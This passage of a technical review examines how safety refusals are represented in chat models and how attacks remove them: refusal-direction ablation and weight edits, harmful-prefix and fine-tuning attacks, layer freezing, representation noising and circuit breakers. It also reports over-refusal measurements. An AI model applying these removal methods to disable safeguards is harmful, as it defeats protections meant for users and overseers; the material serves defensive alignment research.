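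Zhang and colleagues then paused the model partway through an answer and inserted the short marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. Linear probes on the vectors at this marker separated harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5 per cent accuracy. Probes at the last word of the answer or at an inserted line break did clearly worse. In Llama 3.1 8B, the signal was strong at layer 15 of 32, so probes could still detect harmfulness in the middle of the network long after the model had stopped refusing.

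The probes may partly detect the answer's topic rather than a judgement that the model should stop. Harmful and harmless conversations were hard to separate immediately after the prompt and became easier to separate as the answer grew. But the model can also act on the information, since it often refused when Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker and let it write up to 20 more tokens. The table shows the range of refusal rates for Gemma-2-9B across four sets of requests, after 500 harmful tokens.

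| Method | Refusals or stops (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0–1.3 |
| Recovery training | 47.0–61.3 |
| Marker inserted, model continues | 79.2–93.6 |
| Marker inserted, probe stops the answer | 99.7–100 |

The marker recreates the position at which the model learned to refuse, which fits the finding that refusals are tied to the start of an answer. Its effect also suggests that the model already has the information it needs to refuse but fails to use it. A preference loss that only made harmfulness easier to detect at layer 10 would then do little to increase token depth.

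Recovery training was also easy to undo. On Gemma 2, 50 steps of ordinary instruction tuning cut refusals after 100 harmful tokens from 90 to 10 per cent. Qi and colleagues had found that their recovery-trained Llama 2 kept refusing plain requests after harmless fine-tuning, but that test did not begin with harmful text. Token depth can apparently disappear while ordinary refusals remain. The probe still caught over 99 per cent of cases after 1,000 steps, but it works only while the operator controls the model, because anyone running their own copy can leave the probe out.

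Newer models can also be trained to refuse later in an answer. Bach and colleagues used a teacher whose logits were 1.2 times those of the chat model minus 0.2 times those of the base model, which exaggerates whatever safety training had changed. They also penalised the tokens that the base model favoured most relative to the chat model. Starting the answer with harmful text then succeeded in 14.8 per cent of cases instead of 90.1 on Llama 3.1 8B, and in 16.4 instead of 96.1 on Qwen3 8B, but still in 44.3 per cent on Qwen2.5 7B. Because probabilities sum to one, the base model must favour some tokens wherever the two models differ. These tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting, therefore need not indicate incomplete learning, although Bach and colleagues interpret them that way. The results are better evidence that strengthening the difference between the models at later tokens helps.

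### Deciding before the reply

Some developers accept that a few early tokens matter most and put an explicit decision there. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to assess the user's intent, write down whether to comply or refuse, and only then reply. The method is meant for conversations in which the user spreads a harmful request over several messages. In one version, reinforcement learning rewards the model if its last decision matches the conversation's known label, harmful or harmless, and a reply follows. The table gives that version's results in per cent.

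| Model | Measure | Original | Instructions only | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Safe answers to harmful conversations | 59.9 | 66.3 | 90.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusals of harmless requests | 10.0 | 8.0 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | Safe answers to harmful conversations | 46.1 | 71.8 | 93.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | Refusals of harmless requests | 7.2 | 14.8 | 26.4 |

Once the model has written its decision, those words become input to the first layer for every later token. This makes a judgement produced only by the top layers available to the whole network, without a training loss on the intermediate layers. In a related version that used an outside judge for the reward, removing the decision line did more damage than any other change, even though the model still wrote an assessment.

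Ma and colleagues also overwrote the models' decision to refuse or comply. Forcing "refuse" made even the untrained models completely safe, much as starting the reply with a refusal had done for the base models. Forcing "comply" made the untrained models much less safe, but the trained models were still much safer than the untrained ones, so training had changed the reply as well as the decision.

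They report that training changes the model's predictions throughout the assessment, and most strongly near the decision. This result is hard to interpret because they measured it on answers written by the original model, which contain no assessment or decision. In a clearer test of what happens after the decision, they forced a refusal, added the beginning of a harmful reply and let the model continue. The trained Llama model resisted short beginnings well, but its resistance weakened as the beginnings got longer. On Qwen3, training added little protection, and with longer beginnings the trained model did no better than the untrained one.

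## The directions and layers that safety tuning changes

The effect of safety tuning is concentrated in the first few tokens of an answer, and it is similarly concentrated in the model's internal vectors. In many chat models, a single direction in the residual stream largely controls whether the answer opens with a refusal.

### Computing a refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found this direction by comparing averages, as they describe in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the formatting tokens between the instruction and the answer. For layer $\ell$ and token position $i$, the candidate direction is the difference between the two means,

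$$r_{\ell,i}=\mathrm{mean}_{\,\mathrm{harmful}}\,(h_{\ell,i})-\mathrm{mean}_{\,\mathrm{harmless}}\,(h_{\ell,i}).$$

Each combination of layer and position gives one candidate direction. The candidates were tested on 32 more instructions of each kind, and the one chosen was the one that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, with little effect on other behaviour.

To remove a direction, one subtracts from each vector its component along it:

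$$h\leftarrow h-(\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r,$$

where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length one. Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and every token. They added the direction only at the layer it came from. The removal therefore shows that refusal depends on the direction somewhere in the network, but not where.

The experiments covered 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests too. Gemma 7B declined to describe the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The developers of the Llama and Gemma models used preference optimisation, while those of the Qwen and Yi models used other fine-tuning, so the pattern does not depend on a preference loss.

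Editing the weights can make the removal permanent. The table gives the percentage of 159 harmful requests that led to a harmful answer after such an edit. The middle columns show results with each model's default system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's request.

| Model | Original, with system prompt | Edited, with system prompt | Edited, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
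| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |

Llama 2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines. With this prompt, the edited Llama 2 models still avoided most harmful answers, so they must have been able to do this without the removed direction. The prompt's wording doesn't fully explain why Qwen behaved differently, and Arditi and colleagues suggest that the two model families may respond differently to system prompts in general.

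### More than one direction

A difference between two means is always a single vector, however many directions the model uses. Later researchers looked for others.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety, because a request is unclear, and because it is beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, with those for safety and content policy closer to each other than to the rest. But steering the model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones. Some of the internal features behind the refusals were common to all kinds, while others mainly affected the style of the refusal.

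Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, studied how safety fine-tuning shifted the internal vectors of Llama 3 8B. They found one dominant direction that governs refusal and several smaller ones, some of which correspond to hypothetical stories or role-playing. The smaller directions strengthen or weaken the dominant one. Other researchers found that any direction within a certain cone can control refusal. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found such cones by searching with gradients instead of averages. A cone contains every combination

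$$a_1r_1+a_2r_2+\dots+a_nr_n,\qquad a_i\ge 0,$$

of its basis directions. It contains infinitely many directions, but they need not be independent mechanisms, and Wollschläger and colleagues had to take nonlinear effects into account to tell which ones were.

Safety tuning is also hard to separate from other learning. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, subtracted the weights of five base models from those of their aligned versions and found the main directions of the difference. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful examples and kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions. The directions captured about equal shares of the harmful and mathematical updates, whereas directions specific to safety should have captured more of the harmful one. For the same share of the update,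 the main directions increased both mathematical performance and harmfulness more than random directions did.

Removing the directions did not reduce harmfulness alone either. When Ponkshe and colleagues trained on a mixture with 20 per cent harmful data and deleted the part of the update along the main directions, both harmfulness and mathematical ability fell. For a similar reduction in harmfulness, deleting random directions reduced mathematical ability less. Any change along the main directions of an alignment update therefore seems to have a large effect.

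They also found that harmful and harmless prompts produce vectors in overlapping regions. This is compatible with the high accuracy of harmfulness probes, because two groups of vectors can vary along the same main directions but differ slightly in their average position, which is enough for a probe to separate them.

Training that acts on a model's hidden layers can change how the model represents refusal. *Latent adversarial training* adds disturbances to those layers while the model learns to refuse. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), it appeared to make the vectors of harmful and harmless prompts less separable in Llama-2-7B-Chat. An intermediate preference loss might also change the representation of refusal, but a representation with less separable vectors is not necessarily better or deeper.

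### Middle layers in a small model

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, on 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For each layer in turn, he copied the tuned model's vectors into the base model and measured the change in

$$\log p(y_w\mid x)-\log p(y_l\mid x).$$

The largest increases came from the middle layers, and he concludes that early and late layers contribute little.

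The small effect of patching late layers is surprising. After the tuned model's complete last-layer vectors are copied into the base model, only normalisation and the unembedding matrix remain, so the base model should give nearly the tuned model's predictions. A small effect at that layer would mean that the two models hardly differ on these pairs. A larger effect in the middle layers would then exceed the whole gap between the models, which suggests that the patch did something other than transfer the tuned model's preference.

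The size of the effect supports the same conclusion. At layer 9, the average increase was about 160. If these are natural logarithms, the patch multiplied the odds of the preferred answer by roughly $10^{70}$. An effect that large is hard to attribute to preference tuning, even for long answers. The patched vectors may instead have disrupted the base model's predictions for the rejected answers, or carried information about the text of the preferred ones.

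Chaudhury also used LASSO, a regression method that sets most coefficients to zero, to find the layers where differences between the models predicted the increase. Only layer 8 had a non-zero coefficient, but it was negative, so a larger difference there went with a smaller increase. When neighbouring layers carry similar information, LASSO may keep only one, which makes an effect look more concentrated than it is.

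In another test, four directions at layer 9 were enough to reproduce the full effect. Their share of the variance is about 15 per cent in the text but 0.986 in the table. The figures label the tuned model as DPO, but the text describes it as the product of supervised fine-tuning. The experiment shows at most that middle-layer vectors can strongly affect these answers in one small model. It cannot separate the effects of preference training from those of the rest of instruction tuning.

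### Late layers in larger models

Das, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *SPINAL*, locate the effect of DPO in the last ten layers. They studied models from five families (Phi-2, Gemma, Llama 3, DeepSeek and Qwen) and measured two things at each layer. The first is how far the logit lens's word probabilities move between neighbouring layers,

$$L_\ell=2\arccos\sum_y\sqrt{p_\ell(y)\,p_{\ell+1}(y)},$$

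which is zero if the probabilities stay the same. If they move from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.93. In the aligned models these steps were smaller in the last layers, so the predictions changed less as they approached the output.

The second is an exponent $\alpha_\ell$ that describes how quickly the variation in a layer's vectors falls off from the largest directions to the smallest. It rose in the last layers, which Das and colleagues interpret as a concentration on fewer directions. But their paper defines the exponent in two opposite ways. In the abstract, a larger value means a faster fall. In the method, the singular values follow $k^{-1/\alpha}$, so a larger value means that the variation is spread over more directions. For example, the tenth singular value is 10 per cent of the first when $\alpha=1$ and 32 per cent when $\alpha=2$. The rise is evidence that the late layers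 changed, but it's not clear whether their variation became more concentrated or more spread out.

The method is also biased towards finding changes in late layers. Each model's summary score covers only the last ten layers, so it cannot show a larger change elsewhere, and the logit lens is least reliable in early layers. A comparison of the base and instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B is more informative because it covers every layer, and it still shows the largest change in $\alpha$ near the end.

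The last ten layers received between 56 and 64 per cent of the gradient during DPO, compared with the third they would receive if gradients were equal across a 30-layer model. This fits the finding that intermediate predictions match the final one at later layers after post-training than before it. But *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that standard DPO spreads its weight changes more uniformly over the layers than the paper's own variant, which concentrates them in the later layers. Both results could be right because common optimisers rescale gradients, so a layer with a small gradient may still change a good deal.

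Das and colleagues randomised the last ten layers of Phi-2, and the pattern largely disappeared. This shows little about preferences, because random weights just before the output would ruin almost anything the model does. Among the five aligned models, those with higher scores complied with fewer harmful requests. Compliance ranged from 8 per cent for Phi-2 to 22 per cent for Qwen, but the models also differ in size, data and developer. The scores are also doubtful, because the components for Phi-2 add up to about 0.44 with the stated weights, while the reported score is 0.779.

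Das and colleagues describe the pattern as a correlation and distinguish where a model expresses its alignment from where it learned it. They propose testing for causation by copying late-layer vectors between base and aligned models.

### Recognising a request and wording a refusal

Other work points to earlier layers. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* uses the way input vectors vary within the network to identify a small group of neighbouring middle layers as crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. Zhao (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, found that several early layers are critical for safety in models such as Llama 2 and Mistral. Retraining these and some additional layers towards safe answers made the models more resistant to attacks.

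These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. A model has to recognise a harmful request before it can choose the words of a refusal, so recognition may happen in the early or middle layers while the word probabilities settle near the last layer. The base model may already do most of the recognition, and safety tuning could then connect that existing signal to a new response. Researchers looking for the signal would therefore identify earlier layers than those looking for the response.

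The most useful comparison would be to run Lee and colleagues' patching test on several models before and after DPO alone, and check that a patch at the last layer closes nearly the whole gap.

### Training one layer and freezing the rest

Experimenters can also confine preference training to a single layer. In *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025), the researchers added one layer to a language model, froze all the original layers and the output head, and trained the new layer with DPO. The new layer converts the unaligned embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens, into aligned ones, which the frozen layers then process as usual. Any preference that the training adds must therefore come from the new layer's weights.

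The internal vectors still change at every layer after the added one, because those frozen layers receive different inputs. Copying the vectors from just after the added layer into the original model would transfer the whole preference. By this test, the preference has high layer depth, even though the training loss is applied only at the output.

The added layer probably relies on the frozen layers to evaluate requests, and may work more like an instruction at the beginning of the prompt. The gradient of an output loss passes through the later layers before it reaches the early ones, so training finds early changes that the later layers can already use. The gradient of a loss at layer 10 doesn't pass through the later layers, so it isn't shaped by what they can use. If the aim is an early preference that the rest of the network uses, training only the early layers with an output loss may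 therefore work better than adding a loss at those layers.

*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) supports this with Llama 3.1 8B. Training only the bottom layers on preferences improved the model substantially, while training only the top layers gave limited improvements. This is compatible with the late changes in *SPINAL*, because a small change near the input can affect every layer above it, yet training may still alter the last layers most when all layers are trained.

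Preferences can also be added at the model's output end. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) describes a small two-layer network on top of a frozen language model. Preference training changes only the network's second layer, which makes the loss convex, so training can find the best possible weights for that layer. *PALC* leaves the model's layers unchanged and adjusts its output logits, and it did better than most other methods that act during generation. Where a trained preference is located may therefore depend as much on which weights the experimenter chose to train as on the preference itself.

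### DPO mostly keeps an existing refusal direction

Ordinary DPO seems to use a refusal direction already in the model. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) compared models after supervised fine-tuning, standard DPO and several other kinds of refusal training. It computed the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts at every layer, then compared the direction and length of that difference across the models. It also steered every model with the refusal vector from the supervised fine-tuned model and counted refusals and harmful answers on held-out prompts.

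They conclude that nearly all the methods preserved the representation of refusal. The exception, "amplification forward steering", apparently steers the model's internal vectors during training. After this training, neither the supervised model's refusal vector nor the trained model's own worked as well for steering. This hints that acting on internal vectors during training can change a mechanism that output losses mostly don't change. But the model may only have become less sensitive to that kind of steering, so the result doesn't prove that its refusal is deeper.

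DPO can affect other information more. Sinha and colleagues' probes read preferences less accurately after DPO in two of three models, and they found the same decline with ORPO, another method that trains on preference pairs. They suggest that the training interferes with a preference structure left by instruction tuning. Their probes separated better answers from worse ones, and DPO could blur that distinction while preserving the one between harmful and harmless requests.

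### Refusing without reasoning about harm

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment-Weighted DPO* that models refuse by recognising superficial signs of harm. They trained probes on every attention head of several chat models, including Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Probes trained to separate safe from unsafe answers were nearly 100 per cent accurate at every layer. Those trained to separate true from false answers to reasoning questions stayed near chance, 50 per cent, in the first 11 layers and rose only to a little over 60 per cent later.

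Hu and colleagues then disabled the 10 per cent of attention heads in the first 11 layers whose probes had done best on the reasoning questions. The reasoning probes then scored near chance at all layers, while the safety probes still scored nearly 100 per cent. Hu and colleagues conclude that refusals do not depend on reasoning, and report that tests of the models' answers support this.

The probes alone don't justify so strong a conclusion. Safe and unsafe text differ in vocabulary, and a classifier that sees only the words can separate harmful from harmless prompts fairly well. A probe could therefore stay accurate even if the model had lost all understanding of harm. The choice of heads is also uncertain, because nearly all the reasoning probes in those layers performed close to chance. Disabling the same number of random heads would be a useful control. The heads that help tell true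 from false answers also may not be the ones that help predict who would be hurt.

The training results are stronger. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on examples with step-by-step reasoning before the answer, including some about harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers and an average score on tests of general ability.

| Training | Harmful answers, plain requests | Harmful answers, average including reworded requests | General ability |
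|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 41.3 | 17.8 |
| Ordinary examples | 69.8 | 39.7 | 45.3 |
| Safety examples | 43.9 | 26.0 | 43.8 |
| Ordinary examples with reasoning | 63.4 | 28.5 | 44.4 |
| Safety examples with reasoning | 14.1 | 7.6 | 44.1 |

Including the reasoning in safety examples cut harmful answers by about two thirds compared with safety examples without it, and did not reduce general ability. But the written reasoning also gives later tokens more text to draw on, as an explicit decision line does, so this result does not show that the model's internal judgement became deeper.

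In about 15 per cent of the remaining failures, the reasoning and the answer did not match. Either good reasoning led to an unsafe answer or bad reasoning led to a safe one. Alignment-Weighted DPO deals with these cases by splitting the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=w_{\mathrm{reasoning}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}^{\mathrm{reasoning}}+w_{\mathrm{answer}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}^{\mathrm{answer}},\qquad w_{\mathrm{reasoning}}=\frac{d_{\mathrm{reasoning}}}{d_{\mathrm{reasoning}}+d_{\mathrm{answer}}}.$$

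Another language model rates the harmfulness of the reasoning and the answer, and $d$ for each part is the difference in that rating between the preferred and rejected outputs. If the preferred output's reasoning is less harmful by 1 point and its answer by 3, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. If its reasoning is more harmful by 1 point and its answer less harmful by 3, the weights are −0.5 and 1.5, so training pushes the model away from the preferred output's reasoning while still reinforcing its answer.

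Hu and colleagues report that this made the model more robust to varied attacks than standard DPO did. The method adds a signal partway through the text, much as deep supervision adds one at an intermediate layer. Unlike a plain intermediate preference loss, it also adds information, because the ratings show which part of the output was at fault.

### Many layers can write to one direction

A model with a single refusal direction may still have a deep refusal mechanism, because the component along that direction, like the preference margin, is a sum to which every layer can contribute. Suppose one model has a layer that adds 2 whenever the word "poison" appears. In another, layer 8 adds 1 if the request involves a dangerous substance, layer 15 adds 1.5 if the user seems to want to hurt someone, and layer 20 subtracts 0.5 if the setting is fictional. For a real request to poison a neighbour,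 the first model has a refusal score of 2 and the second a score of 2.5. Removing $\hat r$ at every layer sets both scores to zero, even though the second model's score depends on much more information about the request.

A direction like this is almost unavoidable at the top of the network, because the difference between the logits of "I" and "Sure" depends on a single direction there. The smaller directions that Pan and colleagues found are also consistent with several features contributing to one decision.

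The number of directions is therefore weak evidence of how the model decided whether to refuse. Researchers would learn more by testing it on requests that separate the features, such as a harmless question that contains a dangerous word or a harmful plan described in innocent words. They could also disable one layer's contribution at a time and record which requests the model stops refusing.

### What an intermediate preference loss would have to change

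The loss would increase layer depth only if patches into the reference model took effect at an earlier layer than they do after ordinary DPO. The measurements in *SPINAL* would test this less well because they rely on the logit lens, whose readings the added loss directly trains.

The same problem affects a newer finding. *Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) describes a "wrong-dip" in aligned models, where the internal preference moves towards the wrong answer in the middle layers and later layers correct it. A preference loss at a middle layer would almost certainly reduce the dip at that layer. To show that this early correction matters, an experimenter would have to disable some of the later layers that normally correct the answer and see whether the model still gets it right.

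One would compute a new refusal direction for each trained model and remove it only above the supervised layer. If lower layers had already passed the decision on in another form, some refusals should survive. Removing the direction at every layer could still stop all refusals, because many layers can write to one direction. The supervised model's refusal vector might also lose some of its effect, but a change of format could cause that too.

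A model trained with the added-layer method has its preference near the input without any intermediate loss, so an early patching effect would not by itself show that the extra loss is necessary. To compare the two methods, one could train a model with each on the same pairs until both reach the same final margin, then test them on requests that sound harmful but are harmless, or the reverse.

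## Whether safety spread over many layers is harder to remove

If a model's refusals depended on a known group of layers, a developer could protect the refusals by freezing those layers during later training. Lee and colleagues tested this idea in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (October 2026) on six chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned LoRA adapters for each model on up to 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, every model refused at least 91 per cent of a standard set of harmful requests. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, none refused more than 6 per cent.

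### Freezing the layers that restore refusal

Lee and colleagues trained probes on the original models, and these still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the damaged ones, with an AUROC of 0.750 to 0.995. Fine-tuning had shifted the scores as a whole, which affected the cut-off between the two classes more than the ranking. As a result, the probes classified at most 60 per cent of prompts correctly in 49 of 72 tests. Base models separate harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as the damaged models do, so the separation is poor evidence that any safety training survived.

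The researchers then copied the original model's complete vector at one layer into the damaged model, for the prompt and every new token. In Llama-3.1-8B, the patched model refused at most 5 per cent of requests when they copied layer 12, and 77 to 91 per cent when they copied layer 15. Fine-tuning had also changed the layers above 15, but they could still turn an intact vector into a refusal.

This suggests freezing every layer up to about that depth. Lee and colleagues froze those layers in each model and repeated the attack with 100 examples. The table gives percentages, with ranges over three runs.

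| Model | Layers frozen | Refusals before the attack | Refusals after it, with freezing | Unsafe answers without freezing | Unsafe answers with freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 92–96 | 0–1 | 94–98 | 89–92 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 99–100 | 0–3 | 89–94 | 53–74 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 99–100 | 0–2 | 84–94 | 49–72 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 99–100 | 0–1 | 89–95 | 23–63 |
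| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 97–99 | 0 | 92–98 | 65–84 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 91–93 | 0–1 | 87–96 | 70–86 |

Freezing made unsafe answers less common, though it did not preserve refusals. Many of the safe answers restated the request and said it was illegal or unethical, and these were not counted as refusals. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network barely reduced unsafe answers, so the position of the frozen layers mattered somewhat.

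The critical layer also moved when layers 0 to 17 of Llama-3.1-8B were frozen, with patching restoring refusal only from layer 27 or 28 upwards. It stayed at 15 when only layers 0 to 5 were frozen. Fine-tuning can evidently disable refusal in more than one place.

If a patch at layer 15 succeeds, an intact early state is enough as long as the later layers still respond to it. Further training can change that response, as an update to the last layer reversed the preference in the four-layer margin example. If an intermediate preference loss moved the decision to layer 10 of 32, fine-tuning could still override it in the 22 layers above.

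*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* proposed a similar defence that freezes a narrower band of middle layers. Lee and colleagues tried the published bands on four further models, and refusal rates fell to between 0 and 19 per cent. The earlier tests used backdoored or ordinary instruction data, not pairs of harmful requests and answers.

### Where freezing helped

With fewer harmful examples, freezing worked much better. After five examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused 91 to 96 per cent of harmful requests with its lower layers frozen and at most 5 per cent without freezing. The protection held at ten examples but collapsed by 25. OLMo-2-7B kept 95 to 98 per cent of its refusals after 25 examples, while Tulu and Qwen kept some of theirs.

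This could help a company whose customers upload data that accidentally includes a little harmful material. When 5 per cent of 100 training examples were harmful, the frozen Llama model still refused 74 to 92 per cent of harmful requests and learned its intended task. At 15 per cent, refusals fell to between 8 and 14 per cent.

OLMo-2-13B was a partial exception even at 100 examples. When only its top four layers were trained, it kept 57 to 69 per cent of its refusals, whereas OLMo-2-7B kept 10 to 16 per cent and the other models almost none. But training only the bottom four layers removed nearly all of OLMo-2-13B's refusals too. The study doesn't explain why the models differed when only the top layers were trained.

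Training the bottom four layers also did more harm than training the top four. It made 50 to 95 per cent of answers unsafe across the six models. Training only the top four made at most 28 per cent of answers unsafe in at least four models, even though most had nearly stopped refusing. Changes near the output may therefore remove the wording of a refusal more easily than they produce a harmful answer. All these attacks used supervised fine-tuning on one collection of harmful examples, and other training objectives might have different effects.

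### Damage can be spread out too

Lee and colleagues also tried to repair damaged models by editing the weights. They split the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix into directions, ordered by size, and deleted the two largest. After short fine-tuning runs on the attention matrices, the deletion brought refusals back to between 76 and 100 per cent in four models. After longer training, Llama-3.1-8B recovered only 35 per cent of its original refusal rate. When the attacker spread the change over more directions, the model recovered none of it.

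Spreading a change over many directions can therefore make it harder to cut out, though not necessarily harder to train away. *SLDR* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) restored refusals in damaged models by training an adapter on only two layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced unsafe answers from an average of 11.54 per cent to 0.08 per cent.

The repair had some advantages over the attack. Its learning rate was 50 times higher, and a detector switched the adapter on only for prompts that looked malicious. Even so, training at two layers was enough to reverse the effects of an attack that was not limited to those layers.

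### Representation noising

One defence that acts on the whole network is *representation noising*. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, argue that ordinary safety training leaves harmful abilities in place and only routes around them, so fine-tuning soon recovers them. They tried to remove the underlying information from every layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat by minimising

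$$\mathcal{L}=\ell_{\mathrm{safe}}+\frac{\alpha}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\mathrm{MMD}(z_k,\epsilon)-\beta\log\left(\frac1L\sum_{k=1}^{L}\ell^{\mathrm{harm}}_k\right).$$

The first term is the usual loss on safe answers. The second term pushes $z_k$, which is what layer $k$ adds to the residual stream while processing a harmful answer, towards random noise $\epsilon$. It does this by minimising the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which measures how much two collections of vectors differ. The third term contains $\ell^{\mathrm{harm}}_k$, the error in predicting the harmful answer when $z_k$ goes straight through the model's output matrix. The minus sign makes training increase that error at every layer.

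The third term resembles half of an intermediate preference loss. Rosati and colleagues trained on 10,000 harmful questions, each with a safe and a harmful answer. Their loss makes the safe answer more likely at the output and the harmful one less likely at all layers, but it has no reference model and doesn't compare the two answers directly.

Rosati and colleagues then fine-tuned the defended model on harmful answers and used a classifier to score the average harmfulness of its replies from 0 to 1. In six attacks of varying strength, the original model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, while the defended model's stayed between 0.08 and 0.13. Additional ordinary safety training gave no protection. The defence also held against types of harm that they had left out of its training data, as long as the examples came from the same collection.

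To test whether depth mattered, they froze some of the layers while training the defence. The table gives the harmfulness scores after three attacks.

| Layers frozen during the defence | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 1,000 examples, higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 20 to 31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Last layer only | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
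| 10 to 20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

There is fairly good evidence that layer depth can affect how well safety persists. Freezing the bottom eleven layers removed all the protection, while freezing twelve layers near the top had little effect, so the number of trainable layers cannot explain the difference. The layer-wise loss also mattered, as scores after the six attacks ranged from 0.38 to 0.69 without it.

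But the results are noisy. In one attack, freezing only the last layer did far more damage than freezing layers 20 to 31, which is hard to explain by depth alone. Rosati and colleagues also report that the defence is very sensitive to its settings. With a different random seed, it failed against an attack it had resisted in the main experiment, and with another it withstood longer attacks.

### Did noising remove the information?

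Rosati and colleagues attribute the protection to removing harmful information across all layers, but several of their own results make this doubtful. In the main version of the defence, probes distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones with an average accuracy only 0.003 lower than in the original model. A variant with a much larger $\beta$ reduced probe accuracy more clearly but resisted attacks less well. The defence may have removed details needed to write harmful answers while leaving the distinction between harmful and harmless ones intact, but the probes don't test this.

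Information may also survive the noise term. The term compares a set of vectors with a set of noise samples, and the vectors can resemble noise as a group while each can still be traced to the text it came from. People's heights follow a bell curve, for example, but you can still learn something about a person from their height.

A control experiment also suggests that missing information is not enough to block the attack. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned a network with random weights, which contained no information about harm, on the same harmful examples. After 10,000 examples it scored 0.82 to 0.86, compared with 0.12 or 0.13 for the defended model. The random network was probably imitating the training answers without understanding them, but if missing information were enough, it should have been at least as resistant as the defended model.

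The defence may instead have moved the weights to a region where fine-tuning on such examples makes slow progress. Rosati and colleagues' theory allows for this, since it includes both the distance to a harmful model and the difficulty of the path there. That difficulty is a property of the optimisation, so it does not require the model to have any values.

### When the defence fails

Stronger fine-tuning still removed the protection and raised the score to 0.74. The defence also transferred poorly to other kinds of data. A model defended with harmful questions and answers became more vulnerable than the original to mild training on toxic text, scoring 0.63 compared with the original's 0.40.

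Even a small change in the attack data could break the defence. The defended model scored 0.74 after training on 100 harmful questions from a different collection. When Rosati and colleagues added 230 other questions from that collection to the defence, the score after the same attack was 0.01. So the defence, like recovery training for harmful beginnings, depended heavily on which examples it covered.

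It also made the model somewhat less helpful. The model fully answered 71 per cent of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions, down from 88 per cent, mostly because it gave more partial refusals.

### Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training

*Circuit breakers* disrupt the model's internal vectors as it starts to produce harmful text. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained LoRA adapters with a loss that changes over the course of training:

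$$\mathcal{L}_t=\alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)\max\big(0,\cos(h_s,h_s^{\mathrm{orig}})\big)+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\big\|h_r-h_r^{\mathrm{orig}}\big\|.$$

Here $h_s$ is an internal vector for harmful text and $h_r$ is one for ordinary text. The label "orig" marks the same vectors in the original model, and $T$ is the number of training steps. The first term turns the harmful vectors until they are at right angles to the original ones, where the cosine is zero and the term no longer has any effect. The second term keeps the ordinary vectors where they were. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both.

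Zou and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with a loss on its internal vectors, and its average rate of harmful answers fell from 38.1 to 3.8 per cent across ten test conditions, nine of which were attacks that did not change the weights. Its conversation score hardly changed. When an attacker supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the rate fell from 84.9 to 3.3 per cent. A loss on internal vectors can therefore accompany safety that lasts beyond an answer's first tokens. But the training used whole harmful answers, often with the requests removed, so the gain may come from covering the later tokens rather than from the layers where the loss acted.

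*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reports that Zou and colleagues' tests overestimated the protection circuit breakers give. An improved attack on the vectors that represent the input tokens succeeded every time, while the corresponding attack in the original tests of Llama-3-8B succeeded 9.6 per cent of the time. Such attacks require access to the model's internals, so they matter mainly for models whose weights are public.

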